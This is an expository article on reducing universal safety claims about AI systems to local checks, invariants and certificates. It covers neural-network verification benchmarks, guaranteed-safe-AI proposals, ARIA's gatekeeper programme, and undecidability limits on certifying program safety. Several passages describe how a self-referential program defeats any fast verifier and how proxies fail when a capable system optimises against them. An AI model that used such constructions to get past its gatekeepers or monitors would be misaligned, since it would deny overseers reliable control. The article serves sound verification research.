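# Reducing universal safety claims about AI systems to local checks, invariants and certificates

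## What a universal safety claim says and what a check can show

A universal safety claim about an AI system is a statement that something bad never happens, whatever inputs the system receives, however long it runs and whatever surroundings it meets within a stated range. Two examples are "This controller never steers two aircraft into each other" and "This software agent never sends customer records outside the company." Nobody can examine every case such a claim covers, so engineers replace it with local checks, each limited to a bounded set of inputs or a single time step, component or action. They then argue that the checks together imply the whole claim. Researchers developed this method for ordinary computer programs in the 1960s and 1970s and have since applied it to neural networks and to the vehicles, robots and software agents that contain them.

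### The quantifiers inside "never"

Take the claim "this system never does X". Spelled out, it becomes:

For every environment *e* in *E*, every input sequence *u* in *U* and every time *t* ≥ 0, the system running in *e* on *u* does not do X at time *t*.

Each "for every" (a universal quantifier) covers more cases than anyone could run. A small grey-scale image, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^1888 possible values, and many networks take far larger inputs. Time has no last moment, so no test can cover all of it. The environment is the hardest to list, because it includes other software, people, weather and failing hardware, and because what the system does now changes what it will receive next. The sets *E* and *U* are part of the claim. A proof that a car stays in its lane on dry motorways by day gives no assurance about snow, and leaving "on dry motorways by day"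 out of the summary turns the result into a new claim that has not been proved.

The negation of a "for every" claim is a "there is" claim, so a single counterexample refutes it. Here, a counterexample is one environment, one input sequence and one moment at which the system does X. Proving the claim by trying cases would require trying all of them. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He knew that this was a little too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, his essay allows for exceptions, such as a function with so few possible inputs that a tester can try every one.

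### Safety and liveness

How much we can establish from a finite record depends on the kind of claim. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the basic distinction for programs in which several processes run at once, in more possible orders than anyone can test. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen.

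Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first *i* states, and αβ for a finite beginning α followed by a continuation β. Then:

- *P* is a safety property if every σ outside *P* has some beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ lies outside *P* for every β.
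- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in *P*.

A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. If a log has a file read at step 40 and a network write at step 52, the system has broken the rule, whatever it does next. But a log of a million steps with no breach doesn't show that step 1,000,001 will follow the rule. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this one-sided evidence to a smoke alarm, which settles the matter only when it rings. Whether a proof from the program's code can establish more than watching it run is a question about the limits of computation.

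Watching a system for a finite time cannot reveal that it has violated a liveness property. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses traffic lights to illustrate this. If the lights on two crossing roads are green at the same time, an observer can see that a safety property has been violated. But if a light stays red, a driver can't tell whether it is broken or just slow, even after waiting another minute.

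Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" splits into "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops". A safety property cannot require that something happen eventually, with no limit on when, and many safety properties require no action at all, so a switched-off agent obeys the network rule. An engineer can replace a liveness property with a stricter safety property by adding a deadline. "The agent eventually answers" then becomes "the agent always answers within ten seconds", and anyone can detect a violation with a stopwatch.

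To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that cannot keep falling forever and shows that it does keep falling until the good event occurs.

### Claims that compare two runs

Some requirements that people would naturally call safety requirements fall outside this scheme because no single run violates them. Confidentiality is the standard example. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that picks its output arbitrarily from 0, 1 and the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the system is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret completely, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the original system. So no check that examines runs one at a time can accept the original system and reject the narrowed one.

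Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics for writing them down. A strict form of confidentiality, observational determinism, comes out as

∀π ∀π′ : (*l*π ↔ *l*π′) → **G** (*o*π ↔ *o*π′)

where π and π′ are any two runs, *l* is the public input, *o* is the public output and **G** means "at every time". In words, any two runs with the same public input look the same to the public for ever. Two recorded runs that agree on the public input and differ in the output refute this, so finite evidence still has a grip. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind 2-safety, because the evidence against it never needs more than two finite runs. They prove that it reduces to an ordinary safety property of a larger system. One runs two copies side by side, treats the pair as a single system,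 and requires that the copies, given the same public input, never show different public outputs. The price is size, since a system with a million states turns into a pair with up to a million million.

Looser forms of confidentiality do not reduce in this way. Generalized noninterference, which tolerates some unpredictability in the output, requires that for any two runs there is a third that has the secret input of one and the public behaviour of the other. No finite set of runs can refute this, because the required third run may not have been observed yet. Leaks can also be impossible to confirm when a program stops producing output. In Pérez-Acle's version of confidentiality, a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. An observer who sees one report break off early cannot tell whether the program has stopped or is only slow, and so cannot confirm a leak.

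For a neural network that classifies inputs, the two runs are two inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) gives global robustness the form

∀*x*, *x*′ : Φ(*x*, *x*′, ε) ∧ conf(*f*(*x*)) > κ ⟹ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

Here *f* is the network's decision, conf is its confidence and κ is a threshold. The condition Φ holds when the two inputs differ by at most ε in each numerical feature and agree on all categorical ones. Global fairness has the same form, except that Φ lets sensitive attributes differ, so two applicants who differ only in sex, for example, must receive the same decision. The confidence threshold comes from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). It is needed because a network that gives more than one answer has a boundary between its answers, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily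 close together. Without the threshold, the claim would be false of practically every useful network.

### Four ways of making a claim local

A universal safety claim becomes checkable when we split it into smaller claims, each about one input region, component, action or time step. A further argument must then show that the smaller claims together imply the universal one, and what that argument has to prove depends on how we split the claim.

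Cutting by input region means proving the claim on one bounded set of inputs at a time. The most common check of this kind is local robustness, which shows that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a chosen distance of a given input. If the features are real numbers, the result covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but it covers nothing outside the region. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* concludes that local robustness alone cannot establish the robustness of an entire network. To support the universal claim, one must still show that the regions cover the whole input domain, or address the gaps.

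When a system has several components, checking each one separately can miss how they affect each other. Lamport's 1977 example is a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them and a consumer that takes them out. The claim is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and *b*. Lamport attaches a condition to each point in each process and shows that a process's own steps keep its own conditions true. He must also show that no step of either process can falsify any condition the other relies on. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) notes that this extra requirement is now called interference freedom. The component proofs are no longer independent, because the check on one process now depends on the conditions attached to the others.

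A check on single actions happens while the system runs. In access control, the familiar form, a program checks before each operation whether the requester has the right to perform it. To enforce the rule against network writes after file reads, the checking program needs to remember only one bit of the history, which records whether the system has read a file yet. Once that bit is set, the program blocks every network write. Lamport makes the general point that adding suitable variables to a program can turn any safety property into a condition on the current state. No such check can cover an action that reaches the world without passing through it.

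Splitting the claim by time step is the least obvious of the four, because a finite amount of work then gives a guarantee with no time limit.

### Induction: two checks for unlimited time

A process starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Each step replaces *x* with *x* + *y* and *y* with *y* + 1, using the old values of both. This gives the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3), (6, 4), (10, 5) and so on. The claim that *x* is never negative is clearly true, but no finite list of values proves it.

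Lamport's 1977 method is to show that the condition holds in the initial state, and then that any step from a state that satisfies the condition leads to another state that satisfies it. A condition that passes both checks is an inductive invariant. It holds at every step, because it holds at step 0, therefore at step 1, and so on.

The condition *x* ≥ 0 holds at the start but fails the step check. When *x* = 0 and *y* = −5, the condition holds, but one step later *x* is −5. The system never reaches the state (0, −5), but the proof still fails. As Lamport stresses in his retrospective, the step check covers every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones. It can't be limited to reachable states, because knowing which states are reachable would mean having already solved the problem. Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, calls a state like (0, −5) a counterexample to induction.

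The remedy is to claim more. Add the condition *y* ≥ 0, and the two checks become:

- Start: 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0.
- Step: if *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0, then *x* + *y* ≥ 0 and *y* + 1 ≥ 0.

Both checks use only school algebra, and together they prove that the original claim holds at all times. The stronger statement is easier to prove than the weaker one because the step check can assume more.

In this example *y* ≥ 0 stays true after a step without any other condition, so one could prove it first and then use it to prove *x* ≥ 0. Proving conditions one at a time does not always work. Bradley gives a system that starts with *x* = *y* = 1 and replaces both numbers by their sum at each step. Neither *x* ≥ 0 nor *y* ≥ 1 is enough on its own to guarantee that it still holds after a step, so one has to find the pair together. Finding such strengthenings is usually the hard part. IC3, the algorithm that Bradley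 originated, uses counterexamples to induction to help determine which states the next condition must exclude. For machines whose state varies continuously, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the machine can reach from the unsafe ones.

The proof above applies to whole numbers of unlimited size. A computer that stores *x* as a 32-bit signed number, and wraps round when the number grows too large, gets a negative *x* after 65,536 steps because the true value, 2,147,516,416, no longer fits. The induction is still correct, but it describes addition without wrapping, which is not what this computer does. A test of 65,000 steps would also have missed the fault.

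### Soundness, completeness and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a claim and tries either to prove the claim or to find a counterexample. It is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier that tries only the two induction checks on the claim as the user wrote it is sound and somewhat useful, but it has to answer "unknown" for *x* ≥ 0 in the example above, although the claim is true. Bradley describes an earlier relative of IC3 that is complete for systems with finitely many states, but this guarantee sets no useful limit on how long it may take.

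An "unknown" means that an attempt at a proof failed, though it is easy to misread as a fault in the system. The state (0, −5) makes one proof attempt fail, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A genuine counterexample is an allowed input, or a run from an allowed initial state, that leads to the forbidden behaviour. Anyone can replay it on the system itself, without having to trust the verifier that found it.

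A report of "proved" gives the reader nothing to replay. The reader must trust that the verifier is sound, unless it also produces a certificate, a finite object that a simple procedure can check and that implies the claim. In the example, the certificate is the condition "*x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0". A reader can check it in under a minute without knowing how it was found. Pérez-Acle warns, however, that the search for a certificate may never end.

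## Writing the claim down as a specification

A verifier proves the formula it is given, so someone must first write the safety claim as a formula. "The car drives safely" cannot serve as that formula because no machine can decide whether a given drive violates it. To make the claim specific enough, an engineer must choose four things: which outcome to forbid, in which conditions the claim should hold, what the surroundings can do, and how large a disturbance the system must tolerate.

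### Four choices for one car

A specification for a learned controller that drives a car behind another car on a motorway starts with the forbidden outcome. "No collision" becomes "the gap between the two cars never reaches zero". This formula is incomplete, because a controller can satisfy it and still brake hard enough to injure a passenger.

The next part of the specification is the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the claim is meant to hold. In this example, it is dry motorways at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), where the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the controller needs half a second to react. The model of the surroundings describes the car in front, which is assumed to travel at the same speed and brake at no more than 8 m/s². The last part is the permitted disturbance, here an error of up to 1 metre in the measured gap.

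These choices turn the vague claim into a number. The car in front needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres to stop. The controlled car covers 15 metres before it reacts and another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres while it brakes. So the measured gap must always exceed

15 + 75 − 56.25 + 1 = 34.75 metres.

Rain that halves the braking of both cars raises the required gap to 53.5 metres. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the required gap is 91 metres. A proof that the controller always keeps a gap of 35 metres is still correct in both cases, but the car crashes. The verifier cannot detect either mistake because it has only the formula. The assumption about the car in front therefore stays in the safety argument as a residual claim, a universal statement that the argument needs but no check has established.

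### Fitting the formula to the verifier

The formula must also be in a language the verifier can read. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the format that tools share in the field's annual contest. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The two conditions together describe a counterexample, so the property holds if no input fits the description. For example, to claim that a network still classifies a certain image as a 0 after small changes, one describes a nearby image for which some other digit scores at least as high as 0. The tool then tries to show that no such image exists.

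Until this year, the format could not apply the same network twice within one property, so engineers could not use it to directly state fairness and global robustness claims that compare two runs. A new version allows this. Engineers who met the limits of the old version often changed the network instead. The format had no trigonometric functions, so for a power-grid benchmark they added layers to the network to compute the sines and cosines in the grid's physical constraints. The resulting network still contains the part that an operator would use. For a database-index benchmark, the original system was a tree of networks in which the first network's output selects the next one to run. Verification tools handled that selection step badly or not at all, so the engineers trained a single larger network to do the same job. A proof about this substitute does not carry over to the tree.

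### Aircraft and stop signs

Some tasks already supply the quantities needed to write a specification. ACAS Xu advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version that verification researchers use consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write a requirement directly in terms of them. For example, whenever another aircraft is within a stated distance, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory to carry on must not have the lowest score. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark has ten requirements, with four checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each requirement constrains a single advisory, so meeting it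 does not by itself show that the aircraft will stay apart.

Image recognition offers nothing comparable. The inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write a formula in pixel values that holds for pictures of stop signs and fails for all others. If such a formula existed, it would do the network's job. Local robustness stands in for it:

for every *x*′ with dist(*x*′, *x*) ≤ ε, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

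Here *x* is one particular image, *f* is the network's decision and ε limits how much the image can change, often by limiting the change to each pixel. The formula does not include the correct label. A network that labels every image a stop sign satisfies it at every image and for every ε, so the test is informative only around images that the network classifies correctly.

The traffic-sign benchmark in the same contest shows how little such formulas cover. Its proposers trained three networks on German road signs, picked three test images for each network, and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, which gave 45 specifications. One of the networks recognised 96.45 per cent of German signs, but only 88.17 per cent of Belgian ones and 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the proposers had removed the foreign signs that have no German counterpart. Proving that a network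 tolerates small pixel changes to a German photograph does not establish how well it recognises foreign signs.

Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of how much a scene has changed. Putting a sticker on the sign, or taking the photo from a step to the left, changes some pixels a lot and puts the new picture outside the region. The benchmark MetaRoom uses a more realistic disturbance, camera movement in a room, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The region then contains whatever that network produces, so the claim applies to real slanted digits only to the extent that the network reproduces them accurately.

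Regions can also be too large and contain images whose correct label has changed. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using 1,000 images of each kind. For one image of a 0, the verifier returned a nearby image that the network classified as a 6. This is a valid counterexample to the formula, but the altered image does look like a 6, so a person would not call the network's answer a mistake.

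Labelling thousands of such images by hand was impractical, so the researchers used votes from other networks, nine for the digits and thirteen for the photographs. They accepted any label that about 30 per cent of these networks chose. This ruled out 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9 per cent) for one digit network and 12 of 615 (2 per cent) for one photograph network. The researchers then inspected these counterexamples themselves and found that the vote had accepted too few labels. Their corrections raised the totals to 79 of 695 for the digits (11.4 per cent) and 35 of 615 for the photographs (5.7 per cent). The paper gives 12.86 per cent for the digits, which doesn't match its own counts.

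So roughly nine in ten of the digit counterexamples were real errors, as judged by the researchers themselves and not an outside panel. Local robustness is a usable stand-in here, with a known rate of false alarms. Afzal and colleagues then changed the specification to allow any label in the region that the vote had accepted for the original image, instead of requiring the same label throughout. On the same, unchanged digit network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682, and the number of images with a completed proof rose from 294 to 307. However, the formula now depends on the votes of nine other networks, so any error they share can carry over into it.

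### Sentences inside a box

Text is harder still, because nobody can change a sentence by a small numerical amount. Researchers instead use a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues also describe, takes its sentences from two collections. One deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly, and the other with medical queries to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. For each collection, a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the embedded sentences into a positive and a negative class.

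The benchmark's designers produced each specification in four steps:

1. They took a sentence from the positive class and generated variants of it, by altering characters, by altering words, and by having a language model paraphrase the whole sentence.
2. They embedded all the variants, so that each became a point with 30 coordinates.
3. They drew the smallest box around the points, which means recording the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
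4. They required the network to assign every point in the box to the positive class.

The contest uses 1,080 of these problems and gives each tool 20 seconds per problem.

Such a box contains the sentence variants that the designers generated, but the proof doesn't establish which other real sentences it contains. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and most of them are far from any of the variants. The box also contains infinitely many points, while only finitely many sentences of any given length exist, so almost all the points covered by the proof correspond to no sentence.

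A real sentence that asks "Are you a robot?" in a new way may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A sentence with a different meaning may also fall inside the box, and then the proof guarantees that the network gets it wrong.

*NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, calls this problem the "embedding gap". It proposes measuring missed paraphrases by generating further rewordings by algorithm and checking how well the verified regions capture them. Regions built from reworded sentences did better on this measure than purely geometric ones, partly because their size suited the embedding and partly because their shape was more precise. The paper also proposes embedding sentences with other meanings and checking whether any land inside a verified region.

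Even with a perfect box, the proof would cover only the small classifier, not the embedding model or the chatbot that writes the reply. The chatbot may still claim to be human even if the classifier recognises the question every time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The network specifications above all relate inputs to outputs, but people care about what happens afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing specifications about outcomes. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The paper uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider did, to cover whatever correct behaviour matters most.

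Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales:

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the claim covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | A pool of human judges | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | A complete account of everything people might want |
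| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, they require at least level 8 on the verifier scale, where one can run the verifier for a limited time and know how much it has left uncovered. From level 9 upward, the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

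The scheme partly avoids the stop-sign problem. No formula defines a pedestrian in pixels, but a world model can include the positions of pedestrians as variables, which makes "the car never touches a pedestrian" easy to write. The proof must still rely on an assumption about how often the camera and its network miss somebody. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked set of rules for specified traffic scenarios and a smaller core of rules for everything else. A monitor would check whether the car is still within its operating domain and hand over to a backup system when it is not.

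They acknowledge that some cases are harder. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A measurable proxy might track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it (Goodhart's law).

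### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, likes formal methods but thinks formal verification is overrated. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) distinguished the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, with a substantial gap between each and the next. He argued that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody must still show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why one expects that it will or won't.

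His example was a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biology has no complete set of formal rules to start such a proof from, and Hatfield-Dodds estimated that the missing science would take a thousand years of progress. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which needs only a list and a way to compare sequences against it. So does a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Both are feasible, but they support his point about moving the problem, because whoever writes the list now has to make the biological judgement.

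Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about the world model and gave three answers. Their first is that the model can represent its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the bound for that hour is 96.5 per cent, and if ε is one in ten thousand, it is under 3 per cent. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by other means.

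Where probabilities are unavailable, as with human behaviour, the engineer can list a set of possible actions in the model and require the system to be safe whichever one occurs. This helps only if the set is small enough. If other drivers may do anything, one of them can ram the car from behind. No controller can prevent that, so the verifier will correctly report that the claim is false. To obtain a proof, the engineer has to assume that other drivers will not ram the car.

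The second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a proof of safety needs a model that holds for every course of events, while a plan needs accurate predictions along only one. People also might not be able to audit an accurate model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour.

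Their third answer is the best of the three. Every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The engineer who wrote "brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" has given critics a specific assumption to challenge, which a million uneventful test miles do not. Hatfield-Dodds could agree and still doubt that the proof adds enough to justify the effort, since threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit.

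He also objected that today's verification tools can't handle networks of even a few billion parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal addresses this by allowing the verifier to examine a system's output instead of the system. A language model that nobody understands can write a program, and a checker can test a proof about that program without looking inside the model. The program still needs a specification, which is feasible in some fields but not in others. Engineers have long written precise requirements for software, aircraft controllers and medical devices, but nobody has managed to write them for good advice.

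### Safeguarded AI since its change of course

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's early description gave the goal as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

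ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its set of mathematical tools, because general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that £18 million once earmarked for machine learning went to the tools, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

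ARIA now lists eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from AI agent containment to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also has a call inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new focus suits the method because a program's behaviour has an exact definition, so far less of the world needs modelling than for a car or a patient. Ammann cites the precedent of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She largely agrees with the critics that the method moves the problem. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully.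 One strand of the programme therefore develops ways to show human reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

As a further check, the cybersecurity call will have a separate team attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds even though the proof is correct, the specification was incomplete or an assumption was false.

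## Deciding whether finite evidence can settle the claim

Finite evidence can settle some claims about unlimited time, as the induction proof that *x* is never negative showed. But no verifier can find such a proof for every true safety claim about every program, even with a perfect specification and access to all the code.

### A program that is safe only if another never stops

The limit comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If the program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Suppose one did. We could then write a program G that takes another program's code and uses the procedure to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is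 "stops" and stopping if it is "never stops". When G receives its own code, the prediction is wrong either way.

A procedure that confirms every program that never stops, and stays silent about the rest, is also impossible. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program in question. Eventually either the procedure would report or the program would stop, which would solve the halting problem.

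Pérez-Acle carries this over to safety with a construction from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and write a new program that works as follows:

1. It simulates *M* on *w*, with no effect on the outside world.
2. If the simulation stops, it performs the forbidden action.

The new program is safe exactly when *M* never stops on *w*. A method that could confirm the safety of every safe program could therefore confirm every case in which *M* never stops on *w*, which no method can do.

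The result covers any certificate scheme in which a fixed procedure checks each candidate certificate and always finishes, however long the search for a certificate takes. For an unsafe program, the certificate can be the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden action, and checking it means running the program for that long. So a sound scheme can cover all unsafe programs, but it always misses some safe ones. It misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them by hand would produce a complete scheme, which the result rules out. Letting the verifier flip coins doesn't help, because if it gave the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program, one could compute which verdict was more likely and decide every case without coins.

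For example, one short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle tested the program with limits of up to a million steps, and it passed every time. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

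A safety certificate for the Goldbach program would prove the conjecture, and someone may find such a proof one day. The theorem rules out a single scheme that works for all safe programs, but leaves open which particular programs people can prove safe. People can clear a great many safe programs by reading their code, so Pérez-Acle's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is true only of watching programs run.

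For any sound scheme, though, one can write a safe program that the scheme cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that scheme, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the scheme unsound. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program needs little code beyond the scheme's own checking procedure. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was under 1,000 characters each time.

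Anyone who trusts the scheme can follow this argument, see that the program is safe and add it to the scheme, but the enlarged scheme then misses another safe program. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 describes a similar limit. Any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and adding any one of them as an axiom still leaves others unproved.

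### Leaks and missing answers

For a "never" claim, evidence can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance. For confidentiality and eventual response, it can confirm neither every violation nor every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle proves this with four more programs built around the same *M* and *w*.

Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same report whether its secret is 0 or 1.

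- One program publishes its secret if *M* stops, and otherwise publishes nothing. It complies exactly when *M* never stops.
- Another publishes a 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates *M* first and publishes a 0 only if *M* stops. It leaks exactly when *M* never stops, because one report then contains a 0 and the other stays empty.

Eventual response requires an answer to every request, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

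- On request *n*, one program simulates *M* for *n* steps. If *M* has stopped by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It complies exactly when *M* never stops.
- Another ignores the number, simulates *M*, and answers when *M* stops. It breaks the rule exactly when *M* never stops.

A general condition underlies all these cases. A certificate scheme can cover every program that meets a requirement on visible behaviour only if a finite record is enough to show that a program meets it, whatever the program does later. A program that has done nothing visible so far may still do anything. So if a program that stays silent forever meets a rule, no scheme can confirm every program that meets it, and the same is true of breaking the rule.

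Pérez-Acle concludes that specifications should, where possible, require something the program visibly does. For example, a specification can require the program to publish a signed attestation before its first write. Once the attestation is out, no later step can revoke it. But the attestation doesn't limit what the program writes afterwards, so a company that wants its agent never to send out customer records still needs a requirement that covers every step the agent takes.

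His paper is a single-author preprint, and he reports that AI tools helped him check the proofs. Most of the ingredients are classical, and the main arguments are short enough to verify by hand. One of them, the proof that every scheme for eventual response misses some compliant program, contains a slip. It uses a program that answers only after an unsuccessful search for a certificate, but that search never ends, so the program never answers. Limiting the search on request *n* to the first *n* candidates repairs the proof.

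### What a time limit buys

Real gatekeepers don't let programs run forever. With a limit of *T* steps, "it never performs the forbidden action" becomes "it does not perform it within *T* steps", which can be checked by running the program for *T* steps. All three requirements become decidable this way, as long as the number of requests is also limited.

The remaining question is whether a clever verifier could save time by reading the code. Pérez-Acle shows that it cannot always do so. Given any verifier that always returns a verdict, one can write this program:

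1. It runs the verifier on its own code, with the limit *T*.
2. If the verdict is "allow", it performs the forbidden action. If the verdict is "refuse", it stops without doing anything.

If the verifier reaches its verdict early enough for the program to act on it within *T* steps, the verdict is wrong. An always-correct verifier must therefore run for about *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor for simulation overhead. The program can be short, because a limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write.

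In the worst case, then, a check before execution that is always correct is no faster than running the program for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. A verifier that is faster on every program must sometimes return "unknown" or a wrong answer. Pérez-Acle built the adversary for eight verifiers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that simulated the full *T* steps was right each time, because its verdict came too late for the adversary to use. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

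Real computers have finite memory, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* configurations. If it runs for 2^*m* steps without performing the forbidden action, it has repeated a configuration and will keep repeating the same cycle, so it will never perform the action. This makes the question decidable, but deciding it takes on the order of 2^*m* steps for some programs. With only 300 bits of memory, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

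### Admitting enough programs without judging them all

A gatekeeper doesn't need the right verdict on every program. Let *P* be the set of all permitted programs and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper must admit, for instance because users depend on them. The gatekeeper then needs a set *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

so that *A* contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between the two. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, it is enough that every member of *A* has a certificate.

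His smallest example is the set of programs that load a number and return it. All of these two-instruction programs are safe, and anyone can recognise one by reading it. A more useful example is the Linux verifier for small programs that extend the kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code requires whoever submits a program to attach a proof of its safety, so the system receiving it only has to check the proof.

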